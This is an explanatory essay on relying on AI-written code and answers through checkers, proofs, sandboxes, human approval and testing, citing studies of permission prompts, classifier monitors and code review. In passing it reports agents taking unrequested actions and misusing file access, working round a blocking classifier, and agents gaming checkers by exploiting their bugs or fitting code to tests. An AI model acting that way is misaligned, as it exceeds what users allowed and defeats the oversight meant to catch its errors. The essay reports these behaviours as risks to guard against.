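# Using AI-written code and answers without having to trust them

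## The problem of acting on output you cannot check

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce programs and answers that people increasingly act on without being able to check them. Several older disciplines, including software testing, mathematical logic and computer security, offer ways to make this reliance reasonable. They all place a safeguard between the model and the action, such as a test, a proof, a restriction on what the model can write, or a barrier around the running program, without making the model itself more reliable. People using these methods always still have to trust something, and much of the difficulty is in identifying what.

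Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a program that takes 10 percent off every order above $100 and lowers the stock count after each sale. The program runs, and the first few receipts look right. She cannot read code, so she doesn't know what the program does when a customer returns an item, or when two customers buy the last jar of honey in the same second.

A manager at another company asks a model how much the firm paid out in refunds last quarter, gets the figure $48,210, and drops a product line because of it. He understands refunds well enough to check the figure, but it draws on about four thousand records in three systems, and redoing the sum would take the days he used the model to save.

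Professionals are in the same position, some of them by choice. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security software company. In February 2026 its AI team announced that coding agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now write, test and ship its software, and that no human writes or reviews the code. Sometimes there is simply too much output to read, and Monperrus's rule for such situations is to "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that when Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, the result ran to 17.4 million lines of code. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take about 200 days.

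### The parts of the problem

Both cases have the same five parts. The *generator* is the untrusted source of the output, here a language model or an agent built on one. The *user* is whoever acts on the output. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the output must satisfy, and a *formal* specification is one written in a logical language that a machine can process. The *checker* is the program or person that accepts or rejects an output before anyone acts on it. The *environment* is the setting in which the output is used. For the shop, this is the till, the price list and the payment service; for the manager, it is the accounting records and the decision that depends on the figure.

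Strictly speaking, neither of them has a specification yet. The shop owner's sentence leaves open whether the $100 threshold applies before or after tax. "Refunds last quarter" leaves open whether a refund belongs to the quarter of the sale or the quarter of the payout. A specification has to settle such questions, and a *faithful* specification settles them exactly as its author wants. If the wording doesn't match what the author wants, it leaves room for *specification gaming*, which means producing an output that meets the written specification but misses its intent.

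### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checkers are worth building because, for some tasks, confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes, without a calculator, to factor 8,051. The slow method is trial division, which means trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The search can stop near 90 because 90 × 90 is 8,100, so if 8,051 has any factors besides itself and 1, at least one is below 90. The first 22 primes fail, and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times.

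There is also a shortcut:

8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Pomerance suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, fell back on trial division too late and missed the problem.

Confirming the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051. The result is the same whether the two numbers came from trial division, the shortcut, a lucky guess or a language model whose stated reasoning was nonsense. Pomerance makes a similar point about research on factoring, where a claimed factor is so easy to check that mathematicians can manage without proving that their method works in general. The gap in difficulty between finding factors and checking them also widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes, where a computer can confirm the right pair in a split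 second but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible.

Finding an answer can take more work than checking one because it requires search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any checker yields a generator of sorts, since one can propose candidates and test each in turn. The extra work lies in going through the candidates. Whether some method can always avoid that work is, roughly, the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with Sudoku, which is painstaking to solve and takes seconds to check, and report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his own confidence at 96 percent in late November 2026, in *I've been drinking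 wine in my kitchen*. The general gap remains a conjecture because nobody has published a proof, but the saving in the case of 8,051 is clear without one.

Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet takes one line (his example is "Eat only bison and broccoli"), but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. The manager's refund total is like the long addition, because without further help, the only way to confirm it is to add up the records again.

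Preparation can make checking faster. Wei gives the examples of answer keys for competition mathematics and thorough test cases for programming problems, but somebody has to write these first. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that research comparing judging with producing takes the standard of correctness as given, though writing that standard also means producing something from scratch. A user who finds it hard to write a program may also find it hard to write down what it should do.

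Answers of the form "there is none" cause a separate difficulty. If an analysis finds a way to break into a network, it can output the route, and an engineer can follow it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) stresses that if the analysis concludes no such route exists, there is nothing to look at. The shop owner has the same difficulty. She can check one receipt with a pocket calculator, but she wants to know that there is no order a customer could place that the program gets wrong.

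### The general form of a guarantee

Any guarantee about an output from an untrusted source comes down to one conditional statement. *If the specification is faithful, the checker is sound and the environment behaves as modelled, then an accepted output is acceptable.* A *sound* checker is one that never accepts an output violating the property it checks. The "model" of the environment means the set of assumptions about it, and has nothing to do with language models. The reasoning runs in two steps:

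- The checker accepted the output, and the checker is sound, so the output meets the specification.
- The output meets the specification, the specification is faithful and the environment matches the assumptions, so the output does what the user wants.

The scheme is attractive because neither step involves the generator. Philipp, who describes a system for checking AI-written proofs and the answers of automated solvers, states its guarantee in the same conditional form. A certified property holds relative to a specification that reviewers have approved and locked, assuming that everything on a written list of trusted components is right. Philipp acknowledges that "a wrong specification can be frozen", since the lock is meant to keep the AI agents from altering the specification and does nothing to make it correct.

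Each "if" can fail, even for a task as small as factoring 8,051. If the specification asks only for two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, 1 × 8,051 meets it and the user learns nothing. Even with a good specification, a careless programmer could write a checker that compares only the last two digits and so accepts 13 × 27, which is 351. Or the specification and checker could both be correct for ordinary arithmetic, but the checker runs on a machine that keeps only the last eight binary digits of every number. On that machine 8,051 becomes 115, so 5 × 23 passes. The logic is correct in this last case, but someone was wrong about how the hardware stores numbers.

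The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the checker, the assumptions about the machine and usually things like the code that reads the input file. No one can eliminate it, so the aim is to make it small and simple enough for people to examine, and some designs go a long way toward that. The 17.4 million lines of the Riemann proof are in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software in which people or programs write proofs and a machine checks them. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that trusting a result proved with Lean requires trusting only its *kernel*, the small part that makes the final check of whether a proof is valid. Someone must still judge whether the proved statement is the one that matters.

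A checker is *complete* if it accepts every output that meets the specification. A sound checker need not be complete. For example, a checker for factorizations of 8,051 that requires the smaller factor first will reject 97 × 83, which is correct. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. For programs, some incompleteness is unavoidable. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops running, and Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) conclude in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that any sound, automatic method of analysing programs can therefore give only approximate results. In practice, such a method will reject some correct programs or give up on them. Philipp accepts this as a loss of coverage and treats a failed check as no claim at all. A shop owner whose program fails such a check should likewise conclude only that she lacks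 grounds to run it, since the program may still be correct.

### Trusting the model and trusting one output

Accepting a program or figure from a model requires only a reason to accept that particular output, whatever its source. This is much less than trusting the model, which means betting on how it will behave across everything anyone might ask of it. For example, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) says it does not matter if language models produce nonsense while writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

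A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let *g* be the share of a generator's outputs that are good, *c* the chance that the checker accepts a good output, and *e* the chance that it accepts a bad one. Among the accepted outputs, the share of bad ones is

(1 − *g*)*e* / [(1 − *g*)*e* + *gc*]

If the checker is sound, *e* is zero and so is the whole expression, for any generator that ever gets a good output accepted. A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 then wastes the user's time but does no other harm. Suppose instead that the checker accepts half of the good outputs and 1 percent of the bad ones. About two thirds of the outputs it accepts from that model are bad. For a model that is right nine times in ten, only about one accepted output in 450 is bad. With an imperfect checker, then, the user has to trust the model to some extent. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes the situation in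 fields where the only available check is an approximate judgement of quality: selecting outputs that way raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any individual output.

The formula also assumes that the checker's mistakes are accidental. Philipp argues that an agent whose reward depends on passing a check has a strong incentive to find bugs in it, and in that case *e* is much higher than a test on ordinary mistakes would suggest.

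Confidence in one output does not carry over to the next, which still has to be checked. The model may also have changed in the meantime. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model's internals are opaque and that an outside company updates them on its own schedule. A good track record may therefore belong to a model that is no longer in service.

### Four strategies

Instead of trusting the model, a user can inspect the output, require proof that it is correct, restrict what the model can produce, or limit what the output can do. Many systems combine several of these methods.

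Inspection covers reading the output, running tests on it and having a second model review it. It works on any output, including prose, and requires nothing extra from the generator. But it can pass incorrect output. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, and reviewers overlook things, partly because working with AI-written code takes a better understanding of the system than working without it, as *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* argues.

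A user can shift the extra work to the generator by demanding proof with the output. This can be a *certificate*, extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the output is right, or a full, machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input covered (*formal verification*). Kleppmann would much rather have this than review code by hand, and expects the hard part to become defining the specification. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a person checks the short, readable end of the argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical end. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to answers such as tax computations, which come with a proof that they follow from signed inputs under published rules. They do not cover free prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness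 of the rules. The manager could in principle get a proof that $48,210 is the sum of the refund records, but the proof would not rule out a forged record among them.

Restriction acts earlier, while the model is writing. *Constrained decoding* blocks every next token (a word or piece of a word) that could not lead to a permitted output. Instead of a free-form program, the shop owner might have the model fill in a short form with a threshold, a percentage and a product category, which her existing discount program then reads. The model can still enter the wrong percentage, but it can no longer change the stock count.

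Limiting what the output can do limits the damage if it is wrong, without requiring anyone to know whether it is right. A *sandbox* restricts which files, networks and actions a running program can reach. Inside one, the discount program might be able to read the price list and draft receipts but not move money. The protection depends on whether the restrictions hold and whether the person who built the sandbox foresaw how a program could do harm. A sandbox doesn't help the manager, because a wrong figure does its damage through his own decision. The closest equivalent for him is to suspend the product line for a quarter instead of dropping it, so that he can reverse the decision if the figure turns out to be wrong.

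## What human review catches and misses

A person can review a coding agent's work in several ways. The agent may ask the user for permission before taking an action, such as running a command or deleting a file. It may describe its plan in ordinary language before it starts, so the user can accept it or send it back. Or someone may read the finished code before it goes into use.

These jobs take different knowledge. The shop owner could judge a plan for her discount program, because it would describe in words what happens when a customer returns an item. She could not review the code, and she would not understand a command she was asked to approve. Professional programmers can in principle do all of these jobs, but how well they do them depends heavily on the job.

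### Approving single actions

The most direct evidence on human review of single actions comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running commands. In August 2026, the company switched most individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a *classifier* (here, a model that labels each action acceptable or not) decides for the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

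Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

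The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier blocked alone.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic grants, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too. The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that allowed, for example, any Python program, which is nearly the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with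 the permission checks switched off.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working outside their own codebases, with none of their own files at risk, and may have been more careless than usual. Each of them faced only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether someone who catches one becomes more alert afterwards. Still, even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41 percent, less than half of what the classifier caught.

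Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison does not rely on an invented setting, but users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

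People can do much better than 13.6 percent under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved every action individually stopped 59.6 percent of these seven actions.

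Yan's participants had an easier job than the testers. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. They saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for actions they should have refused, whereas the testers had one dangerous command somewhere in a long run of harmless ones. The two studies also measured different things. Most people would agree that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, but a participant who let the assistant buy the lounge pass may have liked the idea. Approval rates in Yan's study varied accordingly. Of the 34 participants, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

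### Ten thousand prompts

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests in a month, and 20 of them are dangerous. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Who decides | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, whole experiment | 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.0 | 19.0 |
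| Auto mode classifier | 89% | 17.8 | 2.2 |

Without review, one in 500 of the actions that run is dangerous. With reviewers like the testers, about one in 580 is dangerous, even if they never refuse a harmless request. The company would have paid for 10,000 human decisions to get this small reduction.

False alarms on the other 9,980 requests also matter, since a checker could stop all 20 dangerous actions by blocking everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives false-alarm rates from an earlier test on 10,000 real actions that agents took for the company's own employees. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter instructed to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4 percent.

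At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the company in the example gets about 40 false alarms a month and roughly 18 real ones, so nearly one alarm in three is real. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from separate tests and Anthropic strengthened the classifier between them. The quick filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms. Even if it caught all 20 dangerous actions, only about one alarm in 43 would be real, and an employee reviewing them would soon be clicking through them as the testers did.

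Reducing false alarms lets more unwanted actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick filter missed 6.6 percent and the full classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who now approves every action carefully. When auto mode raises a false alarm, the agent gets a refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. The decision goes back to a person only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If every false alarm stopped the work until someone answered, users would have a strong reason to turn the checks off.

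### Why people approve what they should refuse

*Approval fatigue* means losing attention after answering many similar requests. Research on security warnings found the same effect long before coding agents existed, and the testers' decline from 17 percent to 5 percent fits it. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

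Part of the problem is that approval prompts can be unclear or turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a flaw. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do (some reports had both problems).

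In one example from the study, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file. Codex requests approval for a dense line of chained commands that checks that the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for the result. The prompt includes an option never to be asked again about that editing command. Short commands can be just as opaque. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script, which the prompt doesn't display. In both cases, the user has to judge the command from text that may not show what harm it could do to the files.

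The 290 cases can't show how often review succeeds, because people report failures and seldom report a permission prompt that worked. The cases are better evidence of what causes failures, and users are not the main cause. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218. Zhong and colleagues describe the user as an "overwhelmed reviewer" and attribute the habit of always allowing actions to too many prompts with too little information.

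Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

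Careful review of code does not carry over to actions. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, which was not significantly different from the 67 percent among everyone else. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones could well be higher. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

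### Reviewing finished code

A person reading finished code can see the actual product and take as long as they need. When a machine helps with the reading, however, the reviewer may show *automation bias*, letting an automated suggestion replace their own search or judgement. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured something very similar in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*.

The researchers recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience, all but one working professionals. They planted 48 problems, from misleading documentation to logic errors, in six small programs in Java and Python versions, between 75 and 528 lines long. Developers reviewed the programs under three conditions: without help, starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or starting from a review listing every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as machine-made.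 The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

Developers working without help found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found 50 percent, but that review already contained 42 percent of the problems on average, so they added very little. If they had found half of the remaining problems, their total would have been about 70 percent. That estimate may be too high because it assumes the problems ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others, but the shortfall is large.

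Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review looked where ChatGPT had flagged problems. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers. Their reviews listed more issues, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the additions were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the planted problems as more serious than the extra ones ChatGPT had raised. One planted bug that ChatGPT missed made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

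The developers who got the complete list usually reported everything on it. Confirming a listed problem was easier for them than finding one that wasn't listed, but they saved no time because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best one tested caught 71.9 percent of a set of known bugs. Such a review would give a human reviewer a much better list to start from, but if people still search only where the list points, they won't look for the bugs it missed.

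Misplaced confidence affects people who write code with AI as well as those who review it. In an experiment Perry and colleagues published in 2023, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure, according to a summary by Wu and colleagues. Reviewers' descriptions of their own care should be treated with similar caution. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

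### Review in real projects

The experiments used small programs and planted bugs. For larger projects, the evidence comes from records of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that project members can discuss and revise before merging them into the shared code.

Lewis, in *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, reports that researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan examined 1,664 merged agent pull requests from 197 open-source projects and found that 75 percent went in with no revisions. Lewis connects this with overloaded reviewers who rubber-stamp what they get. That may be true, but a change can also go in unrevised because it was fine. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) studied pull requests made with Claude Code and found that 54.9 percent of the merged ones went in exactly as submitted, as did most human pull requests. Without a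 human baseline, the 75 percent figure doesn't show whether reviewers were careless or the code needed no changes.

The speed of merging is more suspicious. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared human and agent changes meant to make programs run faster. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was 2.65 hours for humans' changes and 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, for agents' changes. Nobody can study a complicated change in two minutes. But some developers had presumably read the code while working with the agent, before the pull request was opened, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody reviewed it.

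Other records suggest closer scrutiny of agents' code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging, but pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments on average than human ones. Projects that skip review also seem to do so selectively. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. The paper attributes this difference to projects sorting changes by perceived risk. This is sensible up to a point, because a wrong test doesn't directly harm customers, but developers will later rely on those tests as evidence that other code works.

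Defects that appear after merging are a better measure of review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that 4.5 percent of the agents' changes needed a verified fix, 1.62 times the rate for human changes. Both rates are low, but they include only defects that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, and agents' mistakes may take longer to surface. Lewis also describes a Concordia University study of 201 open-source projects, in which agent-written code went unmodified for longer than human code. When it was modified, the change was slightly more likely to be a bug fix (26.3 percent against 23 percent).

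*Who Finishes the Job?* found that changes that later needed a fix looked much like the rest, judging by the information available when they were merged. It concludes that someone or something has to read the code itself.

### Speed and volume

Reading the code becomes difficult as the amount grows. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, 55 percent found large or multi-file changes hard to review, and 51 percent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

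Making code review longer and more formal may not catch more defects. Code review began as formal inspection, with assigned roles and meetings. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments from the late 1990s in which greater formality made reviews take longer but found no additional defects. Those reviews took about a week, while reviews in the Linux and Apache projects took about a day. Much of a week-long review is waiting, so these results don't mean that a reviewer can read at any speed without missing things.

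The size of a change and the number of people involved seem to matter more. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which bigger changes received a lower proportion of useful comments, and another in which wider participation in reviews was associated with fewer defects after release. These are correlations, and big changes may be harder for reasons besides their size. But agents make both problems worse, because they make large changes easy to produce, and a team that merges twice as many changes with the same staff has half as much time to review each one. Amazon responded to a series of outages, some tied to AI coding tools, by requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Lewis objects that this adds work to a process that is already struggling to keep up.

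### Plans, intent and context

People seem to pay much more attention to an agent's plans than to its permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans and 3 percent of its permission requests, so they are evidently reading the plans. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, since users may reject a workable plan because they changed their minds, and it doesn't show how many bad plans they accept.

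A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in ordinary language and comes before the work, when changing course is easy. The user is also the best judge of whether the plan describes the right thing to build. The shop owner, for example, might notice that a plan for her discount program leaves out returns. She would in effect be checking the specification, while a code reviewer checks whether the program meets it. The agent may not follow even a good plan, so the code still needs its own check.

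Developers also interrupt agents mostly because the agent isn't doing what they intended. When Wu and colleagues asked developers for their reasons, 65 percent chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51 percent that it had changed more than they requested, and only 34 percent a risky or destructive command. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, likewise found that permission decisions depended on whether an action fitted the task and on the environment in which the agent was working. A deletion that is fine in a scratch folder can be a disaster in a customer database, and often only the user knows which one the agent is working in.

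Automated reviewers have trouble judging what a user has consented to. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might ask Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier would treat that as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The user knows what the request meant, but it is difficult to reach them at the few moments when that knowledge is needed.

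### Rationing human attention

Some researchers therefore treat attention as a budget. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that beyond a certain point, asking a person more often makes a system less safe. The argument rests on a simulation with 125 agent actions, in which a model scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the simulated reviewer judges an action correctly is

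*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and bottoms out at 20 percent after 65. If the system asks about everything, 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through, because the reviewer is worn out for most of them. If it asks about only 64 percent of actions, 42 percent get through. Asking about fewer still makes things worse again, since the model then lets too many dangerous actions run by itself.

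Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue and that no people took part. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that reviewers get worse with repetition but contradicts the assumption that they start out perfect. If a fresh reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous commands and a tired one 5 percent, even a schedule that kept every reviewer fresh would let 83 percent through.

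Yan's study gives another reason for doubt. Besides the participants who decided on each action as it came up, a group of 35 set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked roughly 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off, and when the prompts came they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 percent among participants who decided on every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, but answering fewer prompts did not make these people stricter.

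Asking users fewer questions is therefore likely to help only if each question is also easier to answer well. Zhong and colleagues propose asking users about the effects of commands instead of the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the end of the session. The user then sees which files the agent created, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The user has to decide beforehand only about accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less often than the usual prompts, with the same success rate. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the harmful changes, but a user who only skimmed the list could approve them.

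Yang and colleagues advise matching the effort spent on human and automated review of finished code to the complexity of the change. Anthropic recommends that users of auto mode still personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. These reviewers should get few requests, early in the day if possible, and each request should show what will change.

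## Tests, fuzzing and second models as evidence

Machines can do some of the checking that people don't have time for. They can run a program on many inputs and check the results, or a second model can read the code and report problems. Neither method is a sound checker, since a faulty program can pass both. But both take little effort, and for tests we can even calculate how much evidence a run of passes provides.

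### Three ways to test one function

Suppose a model has written a small function for the shop's software. The function should sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest, but it mistakenly drops repeated numbers, so 5, 2, 5 comes out as 2, 5.

An *example test* runs the function on one input and compares the output with an answer the programmer already knows. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues give two such tests for a sorting function. The function must turn [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3] and [1, 0, −5] into [−5, 0, 1]. The faulty function passes both because neither list contains a repeated number. Maaz and colleagues point out that a developer who didn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't think of it when writing the program either.

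For a *property-based test*, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input and describes what the inputs look like. A software library then generates inputs, typically hundreds, and searches for one that breaks the rule. In Maaz and colleagues' example, the rule is that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. The faulty function passes this test too, however many lists the library tries, because its output, such as 2, 5, is always in order. A function that always returned an empty list would also pass. The test needs a second rule, that the output contains each number as many times as the input does. Once the programmer adds it, any list with a repeated number exposes the fault.

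*Fuzzing* feeds a program random or damaged input until something breaks. It doesn't require a definition of correct output, because a crash is a fault in any program. Suppose the sorting function reads its list from a line of text, such as "5,2,5". A fuzzer changes characters at random, and many fuzzers keep the variants that reach a new part of the program and change those further. Eventually it produces "5,,5", and the program crashes when the function tries to convert the empty text between the commas into a number. But the fuzzer won't report that the function drops the second 5 from "5,2,5", because returning 2, 5 doesn't cause a crash. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, recommends fuzzing every AI-written parser (code that reads structured input) before using it, because such parsers tend to assume that the input is well formed.

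Some engineers now trust this kind of testing more than review. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* argues that heavy testing with no code review gives much better software than any review-based process its author has seen. This is the experience of one engineer whose career began at a company with unusually strong testing, and other teams may not be able to copy it.

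### What a run of passes is worth

Let *p* be the share of inputs on which a program fails. If the tests draw their inputs independently and at random, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is large this chance is tiny, so a long run of passes makes a large *p* hard to believe. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* passes with no failures, then, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1 percent, because a program that failed more often than that would pass 3,000 tests in a row less than one time in 20. For a shop with 10,000 orders a month, a failure rate of 0.1 percent still means ten wrong orders a month. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million passes.

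The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The sorting function gets every list with a repeated number wrong. Suppose each test gives it ten random whole numbers between one and a billion. Only about one such list in 22 million contains a repeat, so 3,000 tests will almost certainly pass, and the failure rate on lists drawn this way is far below 0.1 percent. But if the shop has 20 equally popular prices, about 93 percent of lists of ten prices contain a repeat, and the function will sort them incorrectly.

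Property-based testing libraries partly avoid this problem by trying awkward values, such as zeros, empty lists and repeats, more often than they would come up by chance. This makes them better at finding faults, but the 3/*n* bound applies to the library's mixture of inputs rather than the shop's.

The bound doesn't hold against an attacker, even if the tests match ordinary use perfectly. Suppose the shop's software accepts eight-digit discount codes, and a fault causes one of the hundred million possible codes to make everything free. A test of 3,000 random codes has a 99.997 percent chance of missing it. Honest customers will almost never type that code by accident, so the measured failure rate is accurate for them, but someone who finds it by reading the program can use it on every order.

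The tests must also not have been used to develop the program. If an agent sees which tests fail and revises its code until all 3,000 pass, the passes no longer come from a random sample, because the agent has fitted the code to those tests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) therefore recommends reserving some inputs for the final evaluation.

### An agent that works out the rules

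Khachaturov advises leaving people to think of the rules for property-based tests because models lack the necessary abstract understanding. But Maaz and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, found models particularly good at it. Their agent reads a function's name, documentation and comments, looks at how the rest of the software uses it, and works out what should always be true of its results. It then writes a property-based test and runs it. If the test fails, the agent checks whether the function or the test is at fault, and reports only what it classifies as a real bug.

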